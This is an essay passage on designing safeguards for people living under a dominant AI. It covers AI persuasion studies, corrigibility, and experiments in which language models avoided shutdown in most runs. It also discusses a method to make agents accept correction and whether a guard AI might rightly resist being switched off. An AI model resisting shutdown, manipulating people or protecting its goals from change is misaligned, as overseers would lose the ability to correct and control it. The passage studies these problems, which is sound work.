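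There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups. Suppose 60 percent of people in a reserve want to redraw the boundary, and each of them has one such conversation with an AI that argues for keeping it. If 48 percent of them change sides and nobody else does, 69 percent will vote to keep the boundary. Human persuaders with the same access would also win, with 54 to 60 percent, but they couldn't talk to billions of people in a week.

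The experiment is a rough guide at best. The participants were paid to discuss British policy questions, and people might hold firmer views about whether to leave a continent. A real campaign would also have people arguing the other side. But a ruling AI would be more capable than the systems tested and could talk to people for years.

In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, about 51 words every 92 seconds, and it did no better than champion debaters who had practised against it. As a safeguard, a clause could impose that limit on any AI that discusses the boundary. But the AI would still be as persuasive as those debaters, and it could hold all the conversations at once.

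The limit might also have less effect on who votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that short AI conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Supplying information changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So an AI trying to win a vote on the boundary could get contented people to vote without trying to persuade its opponents.

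Banning all AI influence over such votes would be simpler, but people would lose honest advice about asteroids, disease and anything else they might meet outside. People could instead require AIs with different goals to argue each side. The Federal Constitutional Court held that democracy needs a public opinion that keeps the alternatives in view both during and between elections. A reserve whose schools and films never showed life outside would fail that test even before a campaign began.

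Drafters could also make the boundary lapse every 20 years unless people voted to renew it. If people didn't bother to vote, the reserve would open instead of staying closed. The AI would have to win a vote each time to keep the boundary, and people would regularly have a reason to ask what was outside.

### Correcting or shutting down the AI

A more direct rule applies to the AI itself:

> People can correct the AI or shut it down at any time.

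Researchers call an AI that accepts this "corrigible". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out four parts of the idea, which Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. The final-say clause does not address manipulation.

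If people can correct every AI involved, corrigibility rules out all three reserves, because people could order the AIs to hand back whatever they had taken. Correction works less well with distance, since an order takes about four hours to reach a machine near Neptune and more than four years to reach one at the nearest star. If people want to stay in charge of the galaxies, they would also have to forbid the AIs to send machines where a correction couldn't reach them in time.

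People in a reserve could also depend on the AI too much to shut it down. If it supplied all the food in Australia, a shutdown would starve them. The power to *correct* the AI is therefore more useful to them than the power to shut it down, since they could tell it to reopen the other continents and keep sending food.

It also matters which people give the orders, since a company could have its AI move everyone else to Australia. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. The paper treats designing a corrigible agent that still refuses misuse as an unsolved problem.

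Most of the research concerns the narrower question of whether an AI will let people turn it off. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through maths problems after learning that the next request would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable of the 13 models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Other researchers found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that nobody has yet shown that it is difficult to build AIs that would obey a request to shut down to avert a catastrophe. He may be right, but he deliberately sets aside manipulation and the other parts of corrigibility, which matter more in a reserve.

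Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to modify almost any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts correction. Suppose a robot wants to reach a target worth 10 points. It has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way, which it can obey or refuse. It could also take a detour to press a button that prevents such requests, but would lose one point by doing so. Hudson's method scores each route by the points the robot would expect if it refused every request, whether or not it does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

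| What the robot does | Points under the original goal | Points under Hudson's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there and refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Presses the button first and refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Goes straight there and accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now does best by taking the direct route and accepting any shutdown. It gains nothing from the button, because refusing requests would have had the same effect without the detour. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the transformed goal does not reduce performance before a request arrives, and the method worked in small grid worlds. A version using only written prompts also made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

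The method covers only corrections that people send through designated channels. Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly discourage an AI from preventing corrections if doing so takes no effort. This gap could matter a great deal in a reserve, because an AI that already writes everyone's news might, with no extra effort, keep people from wanting to correct it.

### An AI that guards against rivals

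Corrigibility is harder to accept if the AI's job is to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, because whoever wants to build one would only have to get people to switch off the AI. *The Oversight Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2025) also shows that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, an AI that had detected a hidden laboratory but couldn't convince people that it existed would have an honest reason to disobey.

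Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the guard's makers gave it a bad goal. If nobody can correct the guard, that is also the chance of permanent disaster. Now suppose people can correct a bad goal in time. Each year, though, there is a 1 percent chance that they wrongly switch the guard off, and a 5 percent chance that a rival gets through when they do. The yearly risk is 0.05 percent, which adds up to about 5 percent over a century and 39 percent over a thousand years. On these figures, a correctable guard has a lower total risk for about the first century and a higher one after that, unless people become more careful about switching it off.

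People could probably keep the power to shut down an AI that guards against rivals without giving a rival time to appear. A shutdown order might require a large majority, or expire after a month unless people renewed it. If a rival would take a year to build, a month would let them inspect the guard safely from that threat. They could also replace one guard with another without a gap. But each of these limits would also give a guard with a bad goal more time to pursue it. Carlsmith doesn't count permanent safety from AI as part of solving the alignment problem, and he suspects that demanding it means trying to control the future too tightly. Someone who agrees would accept a small recurring risk to avoid a guard that nobody could ever overrule.

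Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, so that they wouldn't resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up good opportunities that need more time. The method suits a guard especially badly, because an agent that doesn't mind being switched off early might also do little to stop a rival from switching it off.

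### A promise or a goal

Any of these clauses could be either a promise an AI makes to people or something its makers train it to want. In the picture of AI that Carlsmith examines, only hard power or ethics can make a boundary hold. A promise that the AI has no ethical reason to keep therefore needs hard power, meaning someone who can make the AI worse off for breaking it. Before an AI takes over, courts, other AIs and the threat of shutdown might be enough. After taking over, the AI could break a charter more easily than Congress broke its treaties with Native Americans.

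People could try to keep a means of enforcing the agreement, such as weapons or power stations that the AI can't reach. But a fixed arsenal would soon stop deterring an AI whose power doubled every year. People might do better to rely on a second AI that grew as fast and wanted the first one to keep its word. An advantage of promises is that they don't require the AI to care about people at all, and somebody else can judge whether it has complied.

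If the clause is one of the AI's own goals, nobody has to enforce it, because the AI would want to keep Africa open. But the AI's interpretation of the clause would also be the only one that mattered. It would have to decide who counts as "people", whether a disputed vote is valid, and whether a reserve is open if nobody has tried to leave it. If it got one of these wrong, it would still believe it was following the clause.

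An AI also tends to protect its goals from change, so the clauses can conflict. If it wanted people to have exactly half the galaxies, it would have a reason to stop them from voting for 60 percent or 40. The AI therefore has to want people to have the final say, and to want this more than anything else. In *What Success Might Look Like*, Juggins favours a "fully dynamic" target, under which people can radically change an AI's values even when it strongly believes that they want something else. Juggins adds that the AI must not try to control people to make their feedback more predictable.

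How the AI treats that last condition matters as much as its wording. If it weighs self-government against other goods, enough comfort for eight billion people could outweigh the manipulation of a few thousand. If it treats the condition as a rule, manipulating even one person breaks it, which is one of the cases where Clark thinks his argument fails.

Drafters could add that people settle any doubt about what the clauses mean, much as the German judges refused to let the Union interpret its own powers unchecked. But the AI would still decide whether it was in doubt, and adding more instructions could not change that.
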